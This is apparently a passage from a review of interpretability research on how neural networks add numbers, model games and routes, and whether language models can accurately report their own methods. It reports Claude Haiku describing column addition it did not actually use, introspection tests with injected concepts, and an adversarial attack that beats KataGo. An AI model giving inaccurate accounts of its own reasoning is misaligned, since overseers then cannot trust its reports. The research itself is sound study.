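In the same experiment, Llama answered every question about adding months correctly when the month's number and the number of months to add totalled 12 or less, but only 55% when they totalled more. Questions that run past December would be no harder than others if Llama added six months by moving halfway round a circle, as an observer might expect because other researchers had found that it arranges the twelve months that way. Feucht and colleagues then moved activity from month questions into ordinary sums. For questions that Llama had answered wrongly,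 such as "twenty months after October", the correct total (here 30) came out in 63% of cases, so Llama can add correctly and then fail to turn the total into a month.

Only 28 neurons, 0.2% of the layer, account for most of what this layer contributes to addition. When the researchers set them to zero, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they zeroed the layer's other neurons instead, it fell only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. Each of the 28 neurons responds to one of the six periods and writes to the circle with the same period. The model uses all 28 for ordinary sums and most of them for hours, days and months too, which is evidence that it did not memorise the calendar separately.

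The steering experiment, which altered Llama's circles to change the month it named, is weaker evidence. On average, it worked only when the circles were ten times their natural size. Results also varied between questions, with steering largely failing on "three months after January" and mostly working on "seven months after January". Activity that large never arises in normal use, so the experiment shows that Llama can respond to the circles, but not that they normally determine its answer. The swaps between months and sums deserve more weight because they don't depend on enlarging the circles.

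*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) adds that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) can make the circles in layer 18 closer to perfect. One would expect this if the circles were useful, but this change alone doesn't prove that the model relies on them more.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one for the sum's rough size and one for its last digit. They studied features, which are patterns of activity that a separately trained network identifies and that are easier to interpret than single neurons. On the rough path, a feature for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" activates one for "a sum near 92". On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The feature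 for the pair works like an entry in a table of one-digit sums.

The Anthropic team tested the two paths by pushing features to the opposite of their normal values. When they did this to the "ends in 6" feature, the exact path failed but the rough path still worked, and Haiku answered 98. Doing the same to "ends in 9" gave 91. These results are better evidence that the paths are separate than that anyone understands exactly how they combine. The model could have reached 98 by adding 9 to itself and keeping the tens digit, but the same reasoning predicts 92 for the second test.

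Haiku, like Llama, reuses its addition machinery in settings that don't look like addition. For example, it uses the table entry for 6 and 9 to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

### Narrow rules or parts of one method?

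*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists these accounts as alternatives. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts such work into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp. It places the helix in the algorithmic camp and places in the heuristic camp an earlier finding that models combine waves representing a number's rough size with waves representing whether it is odd or even. The two findings are so similar that the disagreement must be partly about what to call them.

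One neuron in Llama's layer 18 responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five and the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, as in "six hours after 15:00". Nikankin and colleagues' program would probably have classified this narrow rule as a heuristic. But there are only 25 pairs of remainders modulo 5, so a set of narrow rules that covers them all consistently amounts to a general method for adding modulo 5. Column addition similarly relies on a table of a hundred one-digit sums.

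There is even a mathematical reason to expect narrow rules inside a general method. Take a simple neuron that receives a contribution from each of the two numbers and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The contributions in those two sums are the same four that appear in 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those must pass the threshold too. The neuron therefore can't be a detector for "the sum is 5". A network made of such neurons has to go through narrower steps first, like Haiku's entry for 6 and 9. (Llama's neurons multiply two such totals together, which gives them more freedom.)

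The 91% of neurons that Nikankin and colleagues classified don't show which account is right, because a model that added by remainders would also have many neurons that respond to certain remainders and ranges. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence from neurons has a similar weakness. They described the input to each important neuron in GPT-J as a combination of waves and straight lines, with 27 adjustable quantities per neuron. When they replaced the real inputs with these descriptions, the model kept about 75% of its performance. But a formula that flexible could also partly fit a neuron that only detects sums within a certain range.

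The accounts differ over whether the rules are independent. In a bag of heuristics, each rule supports answers that fit it, whatever the other rules do. The six neurons for period 5 in Llama's layer 18 are more closely coordinated. Each pushes in a fixed direction on the circle by an amount that depends on the inputs, and the pushes add up to an arrow that points roughly at the right remainder. Removing the two neurons for odd and even shifts Llama's probabilities towards the numbers next to the right answer, which have the wrong parity, as one would expect from the remainder method.

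Other evidence favours looser rules. Nikankin and colleagues found that some neurons don't activate on prompts that their rule should cover. Haiku has features for sums that begin with particular digits, which don't fit neatly on any circle. Without its 28 main addition neurons, Llama still gets 24% of sums right, compared with 0.5% for guessing, so other components must be able to do some of the addition. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studied a different task, but its point that exact and heuristic computation can coexist in one model applies here too.

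Swapping activity between sums that share remainders would give more decisive evidence. If the small circles work on remainders alone, the last-digit activity for 36 + 59 should be interchangeable with that for 16 + 29 or 46 + 19, and the same should hold for every such set. If the model instead used a collection of unrelated rules, some of these swaps would fail. The model's ordinary mistakes would also help distinguish the two. A remainder method whose rough size is badly off should give answers that are wrong by tens but still end in the right digit, whereas unrelated rules should produce less regular errors. Researchers could also replace the neurons with their proposed formula and check that the model makes the same mistakes, which is a stricter test than checking that it still gets the same sums right.

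On present evidence, Llama 3.1 8B probably has a fairly general method for adding numbers that fit in one token. The method uses the numbers' remainders and rough size, but it is noisy and is supported by cruder rules. Saying that the model adds "without algorithms" therefore understates what it does, though calling its method a "Clock" goes beyond what anyone has found.

### Numbers too long for one token

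Column addition differs most from these methods on long numbers, because the same few steps work for any length. A language model that reads long numbers in pieces and produces its answer from left to right has to write the leading digits before the later ones, which determine the carry.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reads one digit per token, adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates each carry as a continuous quantity. For example, in 123 + 392 + 136, the units add up to 11 and the tens to 14, so the continuous carry into the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100, or 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the first digit of the answer, 651, is 5 + 1 = 6.

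If the model's estimate of this amount is noisy, it should make mistakes when the true value is close to a whole number. With the noise Wen and colleagues estimated, a true value of 1.02 would lead to the wrong carry about a third of the time, and a value of 1.51 almost never would. Qwen's off-by-one errors clustered near whole numbers, and the formula accounted for 80% of the variation in their rate. The carry was also a larger source of error than the column total when the researchers recomputed the digits from what their probes read inside the model. Supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96%, while supplying the true column total raised it only to 90.5%.

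This pattern is hard to reconcile with reliable column addition. It is weaker evidence for a continuous estimate, because a model that used only the next one or two columns to the right would also fail on many of these sums, where distant digits decide the carry. Wen and colleagues also changed the digits the model produced by shifting its activity along the direction they associate with the carry. But they did this in the final layer, along a direction from cases where the answer is 4 to cases where it is 5, so they may have been changing the answer directly.

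Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried to change only the carry in Olmo 3 7B, an open model, while it wrote out its working for longer sums. Probes could read the carries from the model's activity. Dalton then took 64 pairs of sums in which changing one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. The most flexible method produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases at an early stage of the model's final training and 12.5% at the end. Directly copying the activity never produced it. The carry may be spread over more of the network than these methods altered, or the model may not use the information the probes found.

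Dalton also doubts that the known addition circuits are faithful, because nobody has shown that altering a circuit changes a digit and correctly updates the carry. This test suits column addition better than it suits a model that adds using remainders and rough size within a single token, since that model has no carry to update.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small network learned to form an explicit carry at each space when it was trained on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. The paper suggests that large language models don't form one because their training text never required systematic carrying. They can still write the carry in their working. When Dalton gave Olmo's written working to versions of the model from three stages of training, all three answered more accurately with the final version's working than with that of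 earlier versions.

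## Do networks that play games or trace routes hold a model of the world?

A network that adds is given both numbers in the prompt, but a network that continues a board game from a list of moves has to work out from the list which squares are occupied and by whom. An observer would picture the board and update that picture after each move. A network that does something similar has a world model, an internal representation of a domain's state and rules that it uses to choose its outputs. The network might instead rely on many associations between the moves so far and the moves that tend to follow. Researchers have used games, taxi routes and planetary orbits to test which method networks use, and have sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the same network.

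### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games made of random legal moves. Each move was given as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square a player can choose, and the network was not given the board or the rules. Its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A copy trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%), which shows that the network had not simply memorised games.

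The researchers then trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the network's activity. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network. To test whether the network uses this information, they adjusted its activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a disc of the other colour, then checked whether the network's predicted moves fit the altered board.

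Those probes were small neural networks themselves. A simpler kind, which only takes a weighted sum of the activity, had failed, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why. Such probes classified about 75% of squares correctly when discs were labelled black or white, but 99.6% when they were labelled "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. The second labelling suits the game because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the colours are swapped. It also allowed a cleaner intervention, which adds a fixed direction to the activity to turn a "yours" disc into a "mine" disc. The network's list of legal moves contained an average of 2.72 errors relative to the altered board before this change and 0.10 after it. This is strong evidence that the network computes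 the state of the board and uses it to choose moves.

### How local rules can produce a whole board

In 2024, another group of researchers examined how this network works out the state of the board and found no general procedure for flipping discs. One neuron, for instance, responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "belongs to the opponent". The rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board. The neuron also misfires when B4 or C4 belongs to the player, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

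Other neurons detect patterns of discs that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and for about three-quarters of them the researchers found a neuron in the later layers that almost perfectly detected a group of patterns including that one. Removing one of these neurons in the middle layers changed the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average, as one would expect if many neurons contribute to each prediction. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses a bag of heuristics, like the one Nikankin and colleagues later proposed for arithmetic, but they could not rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

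Both findings can be true because the probes and edits show that the network computes the board on its way to a move, while the neurons show how it does so. Inferring from the first result that the network updates the position move by move, as a player would, is a further guess and probably wrong. Each update would depend on the one before, and a game can last 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers that run in sequence. It needs rules that can all be applied at once, even if each is only roughly right.

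The network doesn't always need the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it sometimes gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the whole board. Empty squares are more likely to be legal late in the game, so cruder rules may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predicted moves in these positions, with only 0.11 errors on average, which suggests that it uses both the board and the cruder rules.

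### Valid routes and an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a string of compass directions. Each network learned from shortest routes, shortest routes with noise added to the street lengths, or random walks. The network trained on shortest routes found a shortest route for 97% of new trips, and nearly every turn the networks ranked first was legal.

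Legal turns are weaker evidence of a map than they seem. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will almost always make a legal move because the columns are rarely full. The researchers therefore designed two measures that test more than the next move.

The compression test compares two different routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both, so the network should accept the same ones. It "accepts" a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. A pair fails if the test finds even one continuation that the network accepts after one route but not the other. The distinction test compares routes that have led to different places. The street map allows some continuations after one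 route but not the other, and the test checks whether the network makes the same distinction.

The random-walk network almost always passed the distinction test but failed the compression test half the time, and the other networks did badly on both. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, using real streets wherever they could and inventing one only when no real street fit the route. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. Occasional slips don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

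Detours did more practical damage. The researchers sometimes replaced the network's turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. For the network trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes about half the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

### The same taxi network from the inside

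In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's activity and found a good map inside it. In one experiment, they edited the activity so that it placed the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the destination. The network then output the turn that leads to the destination from there in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they inserted a random intersection. In another experiment, they inserted an intersection, fed the network a turn and measured which intersection's pattern of activity grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 77% of streets.

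They trace the bad routes to a different problem. The network stores about 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their patterns overlap. When a ride has gone on for a long time and the destination is still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the pattern for another can become stronger. The network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Such rides almost never occurred in training. A typical training ride started 9 moves from its destination, while a typical trip in the map test took 32 moves even by the shortest route. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already limited the benchmark's test trips to the trained distances, so that poor long-range planning would not look like an incoherent map.

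The compression score mostly detected problems later in the ride. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, 94 of which failed the test, and in every pair the network's activity encoded the right intersection after both routes. When they moved the destination further away without changing the routes, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the activity still encoded the right place almost every time.

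Their explanation is probably incomplete, and it covers only one kind of network. When they kept strengthening the signal for the true intersection, compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on detours only from 63% to 72%. The table lists these two behavioural measures alongside the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could read reliably from the network's activity, and the share of legal turns for which a probe could predict the next intersection.

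| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Intersections readable | Next intersection readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, with noise | 0.05 | 0.24 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The original verdict holds up for the networks trained on shortest routes. They represent the direction of the destination but have very little that resembles a map. Yet an observer going by performance would have credited them with a map before crediting the random-walk network with one, because their routes led straight to the destination while its routes wandered.

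A small experiment by the journalist Aatish Bhatia may involve a similar failure. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a transformer on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards. But when it started from a board that was one move from completion or already solved, it made a few wrong moves and then an impossible one. It gave its first mistakes a probability of over 97%.

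Nearly all random boards are well scrambled, so the network had almost never started from an easy one. It had seen the last move of a million solutions, but always after a long series of earlier moves. A network that chose moves from the current board alone would treat an easy board the same way in both cases. Treating it differently is a failure of compression in Vafa and colleagues' sense. As with the taxis, this failure doesn't show whether the network represents the board incorrectly or represents it correctly but uses it badly.

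Language models can fail in this way too. In a 2024 test, Vafa and colleagues gave several of them clues about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating, but it scored only 0.21 on compression, because it usually allowed different further clues after two sets of clues that left exactly the same arrangements possible. The models tested are now old, and nobody has done for GPT-4 what Beckmann and colleagues did for the taxi network.

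### Orbits without forces

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. To find out whether a network could pick this up from watching planets move, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly.

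Their measure, the inductive bias probe, tests how a network generalises when it learns a new task. The researchers invented 100 small tasks in which the right answer depended only on the state of the solar system (the masses, relative positions and velocities). They trained a separate copy of the network on 100 examples of each task, then compared its answers on other inputs with those of a model that received the true state. If the network's knowledge were organised around that state, it should have given similar answers for similar states. It often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

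The researchers also trained the network to predict force, then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. The program returned five different formulas for five samples of solar systems, and one of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), did not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when it was run on predictions from the model that had the true state.

This is good evidence that the network hadn't learned Newton's law in a form it could apply to a new task. It is weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network relies on piecemeal heuristics. They left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit in the data was an ellipse. Anyone who knows the ellipse and the timing can continue the orbit without thinking about force, as Kepler did before Newton.

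Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers on simplified orbits and found signs of both Kepler's and Newton's methods. When a network was given 100 past positions, probes could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly, and the force less well. When it was given only two, the force was easier to read than the ellipse. Two positions a fixed time apart are enough to work out where the planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all that Newton's method needs. The networks given 100 positions predicted better, and an observer who looked only for forces would have missed a general method in them.

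However, Liu and colleagues used probes without interventions, so their networks may not use either quantity. Their result also doesn't show that the original network had learned Kepler's geometry. That network received positions as thousands of separate symbols, and its internal arrangement of them was so distorted that a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clusters.

The inductive bias probe also gave a poor result for Othello. A transformer trained on the game was no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer for the same board (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect), and it was worse at giving different answers for different boards (0.62 against 0.84). This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which edited the board and watched the next move, because a network can use the board to predict moves and still not use it when learning something else.

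Vafa and colleagues noticed that the networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same moves, and suggested that the networks recover only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal. But Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi network alongside an accurate map. In that network, intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, which is useful because confusing two of them still produces a legal turn. Grouping by legal moves is therefore poor evidence that a map is missing.

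### Looking ahead in chess

A system could use a world model to try out moves before making them, as well as to track the current state. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through future positions. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one forward pass and still plays very well. To avoid positions where a simple rule of thumb would be enough, they picked 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

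The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could replace the activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. The network's choice of first move depended heavily on the square where the player's *second* move would land. Replacing the activity there had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the one that differed between the positions and the one where the first move lands, had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

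They also found an attention head that carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's. They set the connection between those two squares to zero, changing one of about 1.5 million such numbers. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this cut the probability the network gave the correct move from, say, 50% to 18% or lower. The effect was much larger than that of removing the head's 4,095 other connections together. It is hard to see why this connection should matter so much if the network only reacts to the current position. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and their evidence is strongest for puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

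Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found look-ahead effects as far as the seventh move, counting both sides, and evidence that the network considers alternative lines. But the parts of the network involved varied with the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent recaptures on the square the first move was played to, and much less otherwise. This looks more like several specialised ways of looking ahead than the uniform search of a conventional chess program.

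Even when the look-ahead works, it doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would make if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle or late layer had the winning move, often a sacrifice, and the final layer replaced it with a quieter move. The patching and attention experiments gave much the same results on these puzzles as on solved ones. When the researchers shifted the network's activity away from a preference for safe moves, it solved 72% of the puzzles it had failed this way.

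They take this as evidence that a learned preference for safety overrides the look-ahead. The preference clearly plays a part, but the same push also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than uncover answers the network had already found. An observer would have underestimated the network from its final moves alone and expected too much of it from the look-ahead circuit alone.

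### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked squares, and one wrong push can leave a box stuck for good. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no planning procedure built in. The researchers could predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead from its activity, and they report that this represented plan causally affects its actions. The plan got longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network often paced in circles at the start, which gave it more time to compute, and training had rewarded this. The researchers also got it to solve much larger puzzles than it had trained on.

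*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how a network plans its moves in Sokoban. The network has what amounts to a separate grid for each direction. High activity at a point on a grid means that the network will push a box at that point in that grid's direction. The network's weights extend the planned paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with negative values at obstacles. Because the weights encode how each push changes a box's position, the network contains part of the game's rules as well as its state. Thomas Bush and colleagues also reported planning in a Sokoban network in 2025.

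Design probably explains much of the contrast with Othello. The Sokoban network is convolutional, so it applies the same small set of weights at every point on the grid, and a rule it learns in one corner works in the others. It is also recurrent, so it can repeat a step as often as time allows. The Othello network has neither advantage, and its patchwork of local rules may be close to the best such a network can do.

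### Go programs and the ring of stones

KataGo, a superhuman Go program, gets the board as input and searches future positions using the exact rules, so it doesn't have to infer where the stones are. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent, trained to beat KataGo, that wins by surrounding and capturing a large ring-shaped group of its stones. The attack worked even when KataGo made ten million search visits per move. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer and used it to beat several other superhuman programs. Search probably doesn't help because KataGo relies on its network to judge the positions it reaches, and the network misjudges these rings.

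KataGo's developers responded by adding games of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developers then added examples of that attack, and another attacker won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 search visits per move. Both win rates are lower than the original attack's against the undefended program, so the extra training made the attack harder. But the later attacks used rings of different sizes and shapes, which a human player would handle easily. KataGo had evidently not learned a rule that covered them all.

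## Can a person or a model report the method it used?

Researchers have used film and virtual reality to find out how a fielder runs, and thousands of altered forward passes to find out how a network adds. Asking would be much easier, and a language model will answer fluently, but the answer is good evidence only if whatever produced the behaviour also shapes the report.

### What catchers believe about their gaze

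A fielder who keeps the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rising steadily will raise their gaze throughout the catch, but more and more slowly. In *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) investigated whether people who can catch know this.

At the start of the study, 18 people who considered themselves better than average at ball games imagined a ball thrown from 20 metres away and explained how they would know whether to run in, go back or stay put. Only one, a physics graduate student working the problem out from first principles, mentioned the angle of gaze, and that student got the details wrong. Some of the others said they knew from experience. The rest said they used the highest point of the ball's flight. Typically, they would stay put if that point was halfway between them and the thrower, run in if it was closer to the thrower, and go back if it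 was closer to them.

Fielders can't be relying on the ball's highest point, because they set off in the right direction before the ball reaches it. If the ball is catchable, their gaze rises smoothly past that point, so they can't tell when the ball gets there. Air resistance also makes the path lopsided. The theory fits a flight seen from the side, as in a textbook diagram, but the catcher never has that view. The people who reported using this method had credited themselves with one that an observer might use.

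The researchers then explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change during five throws from 8 metres away. One ball would land short, one would fly overhead, and the students would catch the others at knee height, at eye level and high above the head. Accuracy ranged from 98% to 28% and was lowest for the catch at eye level. Most students thought their gaze would go up and then down. They were about equally confident on every throw, and skilled players were no more accurate than the rest.

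Reed and colleagues doubt that even the correct answers came from knowledge of catching. Someone who assumes that the gaze rises and falls with the ball will be right about a ball that lands short. People can also easily work out that they end up looking at the sky when a ball passes overhead. The assumption fails for a catch at eye level, because the gaze keeps rising while the ball comes down. So a person can give an accurate report based on a wrong theory that happens to fit the case.

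In the last experiment, nine students paid attention to their gaze while trying to catch 20 balls. After each ball, they chose from seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved. The researchers filmed them and measured the angle of their gaze 25 times a second. On each student's catch closest to eye level, the angle had risen throughout at a decreasing rate. One student chose that description, six said their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said it had dropped sharply at the last moment.

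The six were not far wrong, since the flights lasted about a second and the angle was changing slowly by the end. Reed and colleagues reply that people in an earlier experiment controlled the acceleration of the angle at more than 50 degrees, well above the maximum of about 35 here, so the participants here should have been able to detect the change. The earlier result shows that the visual system can use such a small change, but not that people should be able to describe it. The two who reported a drop are harder to account for, though two people are a small sample.

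The study also assumes that fielders use the angle of their gaze to control their running, which Aguado and López-Moliner's later evidence for prediction makes less certain. If fielders do predict, the angle these students misreported may not have guided their running, but they would still have been wrong about how their gaze had just moved.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued more broadly that people often can't observe the processes behind their own judgements and decisions, and instead explain them from the context and from general beliefs about how people decide (summarised in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). A person may correctly list what they considered and still be wrong about why they reached their conclusion.

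### Why Haiku said that it carried the one

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as when the model was given only the sum. Those features combine a rough total with an exact last digit.

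The mismatch is less strange given that the model learned to explain addition and to perform it in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating its training text, where people explaining a sum like this usually describe the column addition they learned at school. It learned to add through weight changes that made correct totals more likely. Nobody had written a description of the resulting circuit for the model to imitate, and neither kind of learning rewarded it for matching its explanation to the circuit.

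Haiku would therefore probably have given the same explanation if it had looked up the answer in a table. This is only one conversation with one small model, but the reasoning applies to any skill that people usually explain in a standard way. A model asked to explain such a skill is likely to describe the idealised algorithm, whatever method it actually uses.

### Reporting learned preferences

A model may describe its method better when there is no standard answer to imitate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess. They gave each of 100 characters a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to +100. They trained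 the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights.

The researchers used the models' choices between new options to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report those weights. The table shows the correlation between the reported and estimated weights, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

| Reports compared with weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
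|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The improvement also carried over to new characters, for whom the models had to rely on existing preferences. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense could help with both the choices and the reports. They note that the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

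The models' reports were therefore fairly accurate, and they can't have come from common sense alone or from rereading earlier choices. But the researchers don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices might instead have given the models a tendency to state matching weights. The weights are also an "as if" description, like Friedman's formulas for the billiard player. A model could choose as if it gave ceiling height a weight of 40 without multiplying anything by 40. We can therefore learn from a correct report what affects the model's choice, but not the steps by which the model makes it.

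*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) offers a possible reason why some reports are accurate. In a similar but restricted setting, models trained on decisions for long enough began to report their preferences correctly, without any training in reporting. During training, the representations of those preferences moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the network that produce reports may be able to use them. In models that reported accurately, the components that mattered for deciding also overlapped more with those that mattered for reporting. The components Haiku uses to add may not overlap in this way with those it uses to explain its sum, but nobody has tested that.

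### Detecting a planted concept

Another way to test a report is to change something inside the model and see whether the report changes too. Lindsey (2026) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded a model's activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control prompt to get a representation of "all caps". Lindsey then added this representation to the model's activity while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought.

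In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 said that it detected an injected thought, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It said this before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the injection. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when it was injected at the right strength and in the right layer. Other models did so less often. Lindsey stresses that "failures of introspection remain the norm", and that the models may have made up the other details they gave about the experience.

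Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it did something. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it didn't belong, and in the next turn the model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added a representation of bread to the model's internal activity before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The model had evidently used its earlier activity to judge whether the word was its own, and altering that activity led it to answer falsely.

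Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass the injection test by noticing something odd, without detecting that anyone has altered its activity. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The researchers could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used, so their results show a weakness in the test's design but don't show that Claude made the same mistake.

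Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activity. A simple classifier given only the input words, before the network had processed them, predicted the labels as well as the models did. When the researchers removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label. The models could therefore have given correct answers without any access to their own activity.

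Results on other models are mixed. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), eight open models did no better than guessing at reporting whether researchers had intervened in their computation. Linear probes of the models' internal activity detected the interventions with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered at exactly chance level, but its stated confidence partly distinguished real interventions from sham ones. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that internal changes do cause changes in a model's reports, as measured by the first token of its answer, though such a causal link can still be too unreliable to depend on.

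All these experiments test whether a model can detect that its activity has changed or identify the concept someone has injected. To describe how it adds numbers, Haiku would have to report how several pieces of activity combine to produce an answer. Nothing in the injection results suggests that a model can do that.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Haiku described its addition after giving the answer, so the description can't have helped to produce it. When a model writes out its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought, the text can be part of the computation, because each token the model writes becomes input to later forward passes. If a model writes "carry the 1" and uses that text to work out the tens digit, changing the 1 to a 0 should change the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model wasn't using the written carry. Dalton's finding that Olmo answered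 better when given better written working suggests that such text can contribute to the answer.

Even then, the text doesn't show how the model gets each step. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15" still has to produce the 15 within forward passes, and may use any method to do so.

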